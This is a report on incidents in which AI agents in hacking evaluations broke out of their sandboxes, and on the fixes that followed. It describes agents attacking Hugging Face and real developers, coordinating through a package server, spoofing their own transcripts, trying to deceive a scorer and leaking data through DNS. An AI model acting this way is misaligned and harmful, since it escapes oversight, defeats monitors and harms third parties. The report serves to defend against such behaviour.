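Once online, the agents looked for material related to their tasks. On July 9, they took over an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal used for a similar hacking test. This gave them a more flexible internet connection. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents.

The main attack began on July 11. An agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose its credentials, and another agent found a way to run commands there. Within 13 hours of the first command, agents had administrator-level access across several of the company's clusters. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026),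 the only customer content they accessed was five datasets. These appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and the similar test.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts, and shut the agents out on July 13. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no tampering with public models or datasets. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The attacking agents had no such filters. The investigators instead used an open-weight model on their own machines.

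When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, OpenAI didn't know that it was responsible, and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI reported unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Agents had regained administrator access to the Artifactory server, escaped from its container, and taken control of the research cluster around it. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors.

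OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym that day. On July 20, it contacted Hugging Face about credentials its responders had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI's hostname had also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

### How separate agents came to work together

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the persistent internal model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. After the attack began, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined it, although some recognised it as unethical and refused.

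The agents did much of this because they had been given impossible tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had also worked out how to calculate the flags, because ExploitGym generates them by a published method. Irregular's random flags would have prevented this. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags, and they gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

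OpenAI's report describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were more interested in learning how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. Their explanation fits the messages better, because an agent that already had its flag and believed its task was impossible had little use for the solutions.

The agents achieved things together that Wijk and colleagues doubt any of them could have done alone. One agent with a large budget gave hundreds of assignments to others. Agents about to run out of budget volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would help the others learn about the scorer. An agent that found a working credential or technique could post it for hundreds of others to use.

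The server also kept what agents had found after those agents stopped running. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to make themselves administrators again. The rebuild in early July had erased the first message board, but OpenAI had trained the persistent model while that board existed. Within a day of the restart, that model's agents created a new board, this time by writing messages as folder names.

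Removing the shared login hadn't prevented this, because the rebuilt server let agents create folders without logging in. ToolsLib (2026) reports that, according to JFrog's release notes, several of the flaws could be combined into a critical attack when anonymous access is on. That setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against turning it on in production. The agents' requests suggest it was on at OpenAI. A separate read-only login for each run would have kept ordinary requests from changing anything, and the server's logs would have shown which run sent each request.

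### What the investigators could and couldn't check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning and about 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most entries were fragments of files. They estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to July 13.

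OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Their scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise, OpenAI's response and the events in May. The accounts of the June 27 alert and the refused connection on July 9 are therefore based on OpenAI's own report, which they hadn't seen before publication.

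They also couldn't run the persistent model themselves. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found many mistakes in its work and can't rule out that it deliberately misled them.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable, because some agents had replaced part of the system that runs their commands so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, though every case they identified was a small test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. A machine outside the agents' control should keep its own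 record of network connections to compare with the transcripts.

### Safer ways to supply packages

Fixing Artifactory's flaws doesn't remove the path through it. In version 7.161.15, JFrog fixed the flaws OpenAI had reported. Willison counts eight credited to OpenAI in the release notes (*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026). In September, Canada's cybersecurity agency warned of another flaw in versions before 7.161.20 (Cyber Centre, *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)*, 2026). Attackers were reportedly already using it.

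The table compares four designs that depend less on the package server having no flaws.

| Design | What it removes | What can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages built into the image | The sandbox's need for a package server | Paths through any other service the sandbox can reach | Authors must predict what the model will need |
| Read-only offline snapshot | On-demand downloads and ordinary write access | A server program that the model can attack | Storage, updates and missing packages |
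| Separate mirror for each run | Messages between runs and material left by earlier runs | A path to the internet, if the mirror has one | A server for every run |
| Shared proxy with no outbound route | The path to the internet through the proxy | Messages between runs, if agents can write to it | Staff or a second system must bring packages in |

Building the packages into the image is the simplest choice when the task's author knows what it needs. This takes more work for large collections, because each task may need different software and every change means building another image. The server that stores the images also has to be protected. On July 9, an agent replaced a trusted image in Artifactory's cache with its own, trying to get its target machine to start from it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. Sandboxes shouldn't be able to contact the image server. If the evaluation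 specifies each image by its digest, the container system will reject a substitute.

A read-only snapshot suits tasks in which the model chooses its own tools. The evaluator downloads a large set of packages in advance and copies them to an internal server, which needs no outbound route. Requesting a package changes nothing on that server, whereas in July agents first noticed one another through traces of their downloads in Artifactory's cache. A snapshot also gives every run the same package versions, which makes results easier to compare. A simple file server gives the model much less code to attack than a full package manager does.

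The main drawback of a snapshot is that some packages will be missing. The first message board started because of a missing file, so gaps in a snapshot could lead agents to the same kind of search. Task authors can reduce this risk by checking offline that each task's expected software installs. The harness can also let the model report a missing package and end the task without penalty.

A separate mirror for each run would have kept the agents from finding one another on Artifactory. Deleting each mirror after its run would have destroyed the key material that agents reused on July 19. This design wouldn't have prevented the escape on July 9, which took only one agent and one flaw, but the attack that followed would probably have been smaller. Running tens of thousands of agents at once would require tens of thousands of mirrors. A version that needs fewer resources stores the packages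 once, as read-only files, and gives each run only a small server program to serve them.

A shared proxy with no outbound route can keep the features of a full package server. JFrog's *No Internet?* (2021) describes a setup with two Artifactory servers, one with internet access and one on the internal network. In its strictest form, the servers are not connected, and staff carry packages between them on a disk. This is slow, and a package nobody has brought in stays unavailable until the next transfer.

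JFrog also describes a looser arrangement in which the internal server requests missing packages from the external one. In JFrog's *One Way Network Access*, "one-way" means that internal systems can start connections to the outside but outside systems can't connect in. This protects a company from intruders, but a hacking test has to contain a model that is already inside. A request from the sandbox could still pass through both servers to the internet, and since they run the same software, one flaw might compromise both. It would be safer for the external server to send approved packages inward on a schedule, while a firewall drops every connection that the internal server tries to start.

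That firewall, like the gateway for the sandbox hosts, has to be outside the cluster it protects, so that agents that take over the cluster can't change its rules. On July 19, the agents used their access to create public load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic. These may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal system to the internet.

An evaluator who needs on-demand downloads can at least restrict the package server's outbound traffic to the registries it uses. OpenAI's server apparently had no such limit, since agents could make it contact any host. The restriction would have blocked the visit to a public bug tracker on July 8, the first known outside contact after the rebuild. But it would not have closed the path completely, because some registries also accept uploads.

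For most hacking tests, the best choice is to build the expected tools into the image and offer a read-only snapshot for anything else. Neither needs an internet connection during the run. OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research containers after the incident.

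## The UK AI Security Institute's range with open internet access

In July 2026, models in one of AISI's hacking tests tried to attack real people over internet access that AISI had deliberately given them. No control had failed, so this case raises a different question from the earlier ones, namely how much internet access a hacking test needs.

### The runs and the alert

AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one by testing seven models on them in 122 runs. According to OpenAI, each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as is usual in such tests, and gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

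In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test's scope.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore went out of scope in about 21% of its runs. The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are safer, since each had only about nine runs. A model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would still have a 39% chance of completing nine without an incident.

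In the most serious run, Mythos 5 mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project, then used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code. One member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it did no harm. AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several attempts came close and that no technical barrier would have stopped them if people had not.

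One agent also left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol, in its one affected run, reused a credential that another developer's model had left in public. GitHub thus connected runs that were supposed to be separate, as the package server had for OpenAI's agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also registered accounts with outside services and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. OpenAI reports no evidence that anyone's system contacted the server.

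AISI discovered this on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day AISI disabled access to the models for all its users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

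AISI responded quickly, but it was slow to detect the behaviour and did so partly by luck. Its timeline of the run covers 34.5 hours. AISI was monitoring for suspicious traffic in general, with a system not designed to follow the evaluation. An agent that contacted GitHub directly would have looked much like one downloading a tool. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

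### Why the models left the range

In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. This resembles the unsolvable tasks at OpenAI and the lost targets in Irregular's exercises. The misconfiguration can't fully explain the agent's behavior, because in other runs it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution and still exceeded its scope.

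The prompt also gave no rules for using the internet. It identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not. AISI meant everything outside the range to be off limits as a target, but a stranger's software project was on neither list, so the agent had to infer that rule. AISI says it had not been clear before that models with alignment training (training to act as their developers intend) needed to be told this.

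In reasoning quoted by iTnews, Mythos 5 correctly judged that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it wrongly treated the two developers it had found there as characters in the exercise because of coincidental matches in keywords and DNS records. When researchers later asked the model whether the maintainer was real, it cited lookups of GitHub's name inside the range as a sign that an exercise character was watching the project, though many ordinary programs make such lookups. Range designers can remove this false clue by keeping public names out of the exercise's DNS records, unless the scenario needs them.

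AISI also blames being too slow to revisit an old decision as models improved. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable given the benefits when models were weaker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that open access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time and no longer is.

### The October experiments

AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up studies on October 23. For AISI's study, Järviniemi and colleagues ran the replays described earlier, in which telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test didn't lower the attack rate. The model could continue for up to 50 turns in each replay, and a simulator made up the result of every command.

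The added facts did change the model's answers to direct questions. Given about four of them, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better than the facts, but it failed in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 31%. The replays also begin when the model is about to attack, so they don't measure how well a clear rule given at the start of a run would work.

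Other models had a similar gap between words and actions. Of the seven models the researchers tested this way, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Claude models. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

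To check whether the behaviour was specific to this run, Järviniemi and colleagues used the 100 simulated scenarios from their study of how models read certificates. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not proceeding |
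|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters for network design. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it met or expected obstacles, such as difficulty in creating an account. Its zero in that column is therefore little reassurance about what it would do on a more open connection, or what a more capable model with the same inclinations would do. In one run, Mythos 5 abandoned its plan because an ordinary egress rule blocked the port it needed to send email, rather than through its own judgement.

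The simulated rates may not carry over to a live network. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might act differently when they are real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer Claude models' lower rates. Evaluators can choose a network without settling that question. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

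### Does a realistic test need the internet?

AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it, which is also Irregular's reason for controlled access. If a sealed test underestimates a model, a developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. The resulting attacks would also harm real people, possibly many more than the one maintainer on GitHub.

Critics doubt that this justifies an unrestricted connection. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was most surprised that AISI ran the agents without any network sandboxing. Given that the classifiers were off too, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". His description is slightly too broad, because the virtual machines protected AISI's own systems and no agent tried to break out of them, but they did not protect anyone outside AISI. It is also hard to defend the open connection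 on practical grounds, since AISI already had fine-grained network controls and used them in its other evaluations.

The claim that sealed tests understate models' ability is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown, which makes the disagreement harder to resolve. Neither AISI nor Irregular appears to have published a comparison of the same model on the same range with and without internet access. AISI lists two studies, one of them with Irregular, which found that larger computing budgets raise models' measured ability, but it lists no such study of internet access.

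Internet access can also raise a score by letting a model look up the answer. In July 2026, a week before the Tor alert, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and CAISI had found models looking up answers online. Comparing only open and sealed runs would not separate the benefit of downloading tools from the benefit of finding a published solution. A better experiment would have three conditions: a sealed range with a basic set of tools, the same range with a large set of tools installed, and a range with web access. If the second and third gave similar scores, the evaluator could install the tools and keep the range sealed.

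Such an experiment needs about 390 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 30% to 60% takes about 40 per condition. AISI's 43 Mythos 5 runs, divided between two conditions, would have been too few even for that. Running the third condition on the open internet would also be dangerous. At the rate AISI observed, 390 runs of Mythos 5 with open access would include about 80 with unsanctioned actions, so that condition would have to be restricted too.

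AISI could get a first answer more easily from existing transcripts. It could take the runs in which a model made progress on the range, count how many depended on something from the internet, and note what it was. If nearly all the useful downloads were common tools, that would be good evidence for sealing the range. If models often needed a recent vulnerability report or an obscure program, the argument for some access would be stronger.

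Realism is also a weaker reason for open internet access than it first appears. Real attackers deceive software maintainers and plant malicious code. AISI's agents did both, and AISI rightly counted this as a failure of the test, because no evaluator can let a model use these methods on people who haven't agreed to take part. An open connection therefore makes a test more realistic mainly by letting the model look things up and download software. Attackers also rent outside servers, for example to receive stolen data, but an evaluator can put one inside the range. The model can do all of this without being able to write to strangers.

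### Between a sealed range and an open one

Several arrangements give a model some of what the internet offers. The table compares their likely effects on the attack on the open-source project.

| Arrangement | What the model can use | Would it have stopped the malicious submission? | Main cost to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded tools | Software chosen before the run | Yes | An unexpected tool is unavailable |
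| Recorded web pages | A stored collection of pages | Yes | Pages are missing or out of date |
| Read-only access | Live pages and downloads | Yes, if the filter blocks every kind of upload | Sites that need a login or a form don't work |
| Destinations chosen for each task | Listed sites only | Only if GitHub is off the list or limited to reading | The author must predict which sites matter |
| Live supervision | Whatever the connection allows, until someone intervenes | Only if the supervisor acts before the model submits the code | Delays, and staff for runs that last more than a day |

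AISI said it opened internet access to let agents download tools, and preloading those tools would serve the same purpose. Choosing them is difficult, but past transcripts can help with this too. An evaluator can list every program that agents fetched in earlier runs, remove those that contain solutions, and install the rest. The list will favour tools that older models used, so newer models should be able to report missing ones. If agents request the same program in several runs, the evaluator can add it and repeat the test.

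A model that needs to read documentation or look up a known vulnerability can use recorded pages. The evaluator collects the pages beforehand and serves them inside the range with a search tool, much as TopGen does for human trainees. Unlike with the live web, the evaluator can remove walkthroughs in advance, and every run uses the same pages, which makes scores easier to compare. Recorded pages work badly for open-ended research because the model can find only what the evaluator collected.

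A recording can't reply to messages, so evaluators who want to know whether a model would deceive a maintainer have to build a code-hosting site inside the range and have another program play the maintainer. The 100 scenarios show that this method can reveal a great deal without putting anyone at risk, but also that a model may behave differently if it notices the simulation.

Read-only access lets a model read the live web but removes most ways of affecting it. A filter that blocked uploads would have prevented Mythos 5 from registering accounts and sending code or messages over the web. Filtering encrypted sites this way requires TLS interception, and the operators must also close every other route, including email and Tor. Even then, read-only access to the whole web isn't safe enough for a hacking test, because an attack on a badly secured website can fit inside an ordinary page request,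 and a filter that checks only the type of request would let it through.

That is a good reason to combine read-only access with a list of destinations for each task. GitHub is the hardest site to classify because many hacking tools come from there, but it is also where Mythos 5 attacked the project and left its messages. On GitHub, AISI could permit only downloads from the repositories that a task needs. The agent could still have mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, but it could not have contacted them through GitHub. AISI is building finer controls of this kind into its ranges. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access.

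Live supervision is the least restrictive arrangement and the least dependable by itself. In response to the summer's incidents, the NCSC called for real-time oversight and warned that detecting an incident afterwards will not be enough. AISI needed up to an hour to shut everything down, which is fast for a security team, but a model can submit code in seconds. A supervisor who only watches will usually be too late to stop the first harmful request and can prevent only later ones.

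Holding requests for approval works better. The network allows routine downloads from listed sites and holds anything else, such as an upload or a request to a new destination, until a person approves it. The number of approvals stays manageable if the list covers ordinary use. When nobody is on duty, the harness can pause the run, which delays it but has little other effect if the exercise's own clocks and time limits pause too. The supervisor should see the request itself and not just the model's explanation, because Mythos 5's reasoning had led a monitor to accept its attack on PyPI.

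Laboratories have begun to use automated monitors for this work. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. A flag is useful only if something then blocks the request, and monitors will miss some cases, so limits on uploads and destinations are still needed.

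Evaluators can also supervise by running a few tests and reading the transcripts before starting more. In AISI's evaluation, reading 13 Mythos 5 transcripts would have given about a 95% chance of finding at least one unsanctioned action, and pausing to read them could have prevented some of the later attempts against outsiders. This approach would have been impractical for Irregular's exercises, where a reviewer might have had to read 30,000 transcripts to find one attack. Even a pilot batch needs a restricted connection, because reviewing it afterward doesn't protect anyone the model contacted while it was running.

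## How laboratories rebuilt and verified their test networks

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped hacking evaluations after the July incidents and restarted them on stricter terms. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had several layers, but its package server was a way around them. Both companies have since added barriers that should hold if another fails. In September, one of OpenAI's models found another way out, and the expected automatic shutdown didn't happen.

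### What Anthropic requires of outside testers

On August 31, Anthropic published a set of practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It had already asked every such organisation to commit to them. The practices apply whenever a partner runs hacking evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents, and Anthropic also follows them internally. The table lists each requirement with the failure it addresses.

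| Requirement | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default, and no outside connection except to the model's API | Irregular's exercises were open by mistake, and AISI's range was open on purpose |
| API keys kept outside the test environment | No disclosed incident began with a stolen model key, but agents often used other credentials they found |
| Configuration verified before every evaluation | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the exercises were online |
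| The model tries to escape the sandbox before the evaluation | OpenAI's package server had flaws that nobody knew about |
| Every challenge solvable in principle | Models looked elsewhere when a target was offline or a task was impossible |
| Scope stated in every prompt, as instructions | Prompts said there was no internet access, so models took real systems for simulated ones |
| Live monitoring that can end the run | Runs with up to 34 hours of active work reached real systems unnoticed |

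Evaluators also have to turn off any web search that the model's provider runs on its own servers. When a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. AISI's July range probably wouldn't have met this condition, because AISI's monitoring wasn't designed to follow the evaluation.

In the escape test, the model examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the sandbox has no internet connection and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing at length, since an evaluation can involve thousands of runs. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. In an evaluation of 5,000 runs, that rate would allow up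 to 150 escapes if the model tried as hard in every run as it did in the test. In most runs it won't, but 100 failed attempts are still weak evidence that the sandbox is secure enough for an evaluation of that size.

Checking before the run that a challenge is solvable would have caught some of OpenAI's impossible tasks, but not the Irregular target that shut down during the run.

Anthropic's rule is to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the network is open by mistake and the factual claim is then false. OpenAI has some evidence that instructions matter. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, its models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems fell to less than 1% relative to the baseline when they ran with the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product. OpenAI changed the harness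 and the prompt together, so the experiments don't show how much the prompt contributed.

### Anthropic's changes to its own tests

Anthropic also built a classifier that checks a model's actions in real time for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape the test environment or probe it aggressively. When it flags an action, it stops the command from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Detection is difficult in a hacking test because the classifier has to distinguish hacking that is part of the exercise from hacking aimed at the sandbox around it.

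If a model earned less reward during training whenever the classifier stopped it, the model could learn to avoid detection, so Anthropic further modified the training version of the classifier to remove that incentive.

Anthropic moved its high-risk hacking sandboxes to stronger isolation and has its unreleased models search the virtualisation software for weaknesses. It also ran monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In those that used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used. None led to systems outside the sandbox being compromised, but they show that Irregular wasn't the only organisation whose staff were wrong about its settings. Anthropic was still correcting the misconfigurations at the end of August.

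In April the company had begun a large security effort, moving about 150 product engineers onto it, and had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. According to Anthropic, this work missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By October it had also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

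### OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack

The plan in OpenAI's August technical report assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine. It therefore bars high-risk workloads from direct and transitive internet access. Transitive access is a connection through another machine that is online, as the package server was in July. High-risk workloads can use only a service that supplies stored web content. Other research workloads may fetch live pages only after a case-by-case decision.

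Two separate sets of network controls enforce this, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. Additional controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own boundary or opening a new path. High-risk model-written code has to run in a virtual machine, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that such code can still contact. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated programs that regularly test the controls.

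The changes slowed OpenAI's research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the training stage in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models meant for release. As of August 18, many workloads had yet to move to the new environments. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

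### The September 20 lookup

On September 20, an internal research model that had been asked to work out from clues who wrote a blog post got limited internet access through the name server. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the search tool gave no useful results and that the model tried to contact search engines directly but failed. The model then found that the name server forwarded lookups to the outside, and used them to send questions to a public chatbot. The chatbot didn't identify the person and asked for more information, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

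The direct connections had failed, as OpenAI intended, so a test of whether the sandbox blocked web access would have passed that morning. The model didn't need a software flaw, because name servers normally forward lookups and OpenAI hadn't restricted this one enough.

OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should stop at all. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the September alert had that priority, the rule failed about a month after OpenAI published it.

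OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on October 1, but decided not to resume training the model involved. It added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have stopped this access, and limited lookups to approved domains and record types.

### An offline copy of the web, and agents sent to break out of it

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes the resulting network. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models, and runs most evaluations, without live internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents keep their browsers and coding tools but use them on stored and indexed web pages. OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until it considers its safeguards good enough to allow more live access, and it hasn't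 specified what that would take.

The network isn't physically disconnected. OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and its own testing agents gained limited internet access through flaws in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. This was a smaller version of the July problem.

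Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, had told The Stack that the July environment should have made outbound traffic impossible. He pointed to data diodes, which are hardware devices that let data pass in only one direction, and called them standard in high-security tests. Diodes would suit some of these connections, since packages could enter through one and logs could leave through another to an offline collector. A diode wouldn't work for authentication, which needs a reply, or for the harness, which has to send commands in and read the results.

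In OpenAI's unusually demanding tests, teams of agents worked on isolated copies of its research infrastructure and had the source code, configuration details and descriptions of possible weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) lists their three objectives: reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate between sandboxes that should be separate. In extra tests, OpenAI assumed, rightly given what the agents did in July, that an agent had already left its sandbox, evaded the monitors and taken over the host, and checked whether it could still get online.

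The agents escaped from virtual machines by combining several flaws. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would have detected. The result also depends on the monitors, which had weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

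OpenAI has made this kind of testing permanent. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company contains models with restricted sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these barriers. OpenAI uses the tests as evidence in its safety cases, the arguments it relies on to decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead.

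### A limit of 35 seconds

On November 9, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that Control Room gives every research job a unique number. The job sends this number with each request to a model, and the program running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone stops the job, the model produces no further output for it. If Control Room goes down, every job is refused.

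The 35-second limit runs from the order to stop until the last possible output. The delay exists because the programs that run the models briefly store recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the check is in the software that runs the models because researchers write the code for individual jobs and change it often. With the check there, a faulty or compromised experiment can't ignore the order.

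This fixes the slowest part of the September response, but only if someone orders a stop. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern, and staff may need another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an attack could continue for about an hour before the 35 seconds begin. That is fast enough to interrupt a campaign like the one against Hugging Face, but too slow to prevent a single malicious upload. For severe alerts, the monitor can send the stop order itself, which removes most of the delay.

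A program that the model has started, such as a scan or a relay, can keep running in the sandbox after the model stops producing output. The order to halt a hacking test should therefore also close the sandbox's network and shut down its machines.

### A check to run before each test

Both companies' rules depend on someone confirming that a network is closed. Anthropic requires this before every evaluation but lets its partners choose the method. The procedure below adds the lessons from September to the connectivity test described earlier. It uses the three-machine exercise whose web server is `portal.corp.test`.

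The script uses the same image and settings as the real test. The evaluator needs its own domain as well as the outside server, and both must record every contact. The harness starts the model only if the results from inside and outside the test network both match the table.

| Test | What the script tries | Expected result inside | Expected record outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise names | Look up `portal.corp.test` | The web server's private address | No contact |
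| Public names | Look up a new random name under the evaluator's domain | No address | The domain's name server receives no query |
| IPv4 addresses | Contact the outside server by number, on several ports and protocols | No route, or a timeout | The outside server receives nothing |
| IPv6 addresses | The same, using the server's IPv6 address | No route, or a timeout | The outside server receives nothing |
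| Package service | Request a stocked package, request one found only on the public registry, then try to write a file | The first installs, the second is missing, and the server refuses the file | The firewall sees no outbound attempt by the package server |
| Neighbouring runs | Contact a second test run, and look for a marker it tried to leave on shared services | No connection and no marker | The second run's own record shows no contact |
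| Certificates | Connect to three temporary servers in the range, described below | One accepted, two rejected | No contact |

The test of public names needs the outside record because the script alone can miss a leak. If the exercise's name server forwards the query and the evaluator's server replies that the name doesn't exist, the script gets the same answer as it would on a sealed network. The name has to be new each time because a stored answer from an earlier test would hide the leak. The script should also repeat the lookup for several record types, since OpenAI had to restrict record types as well as domains.

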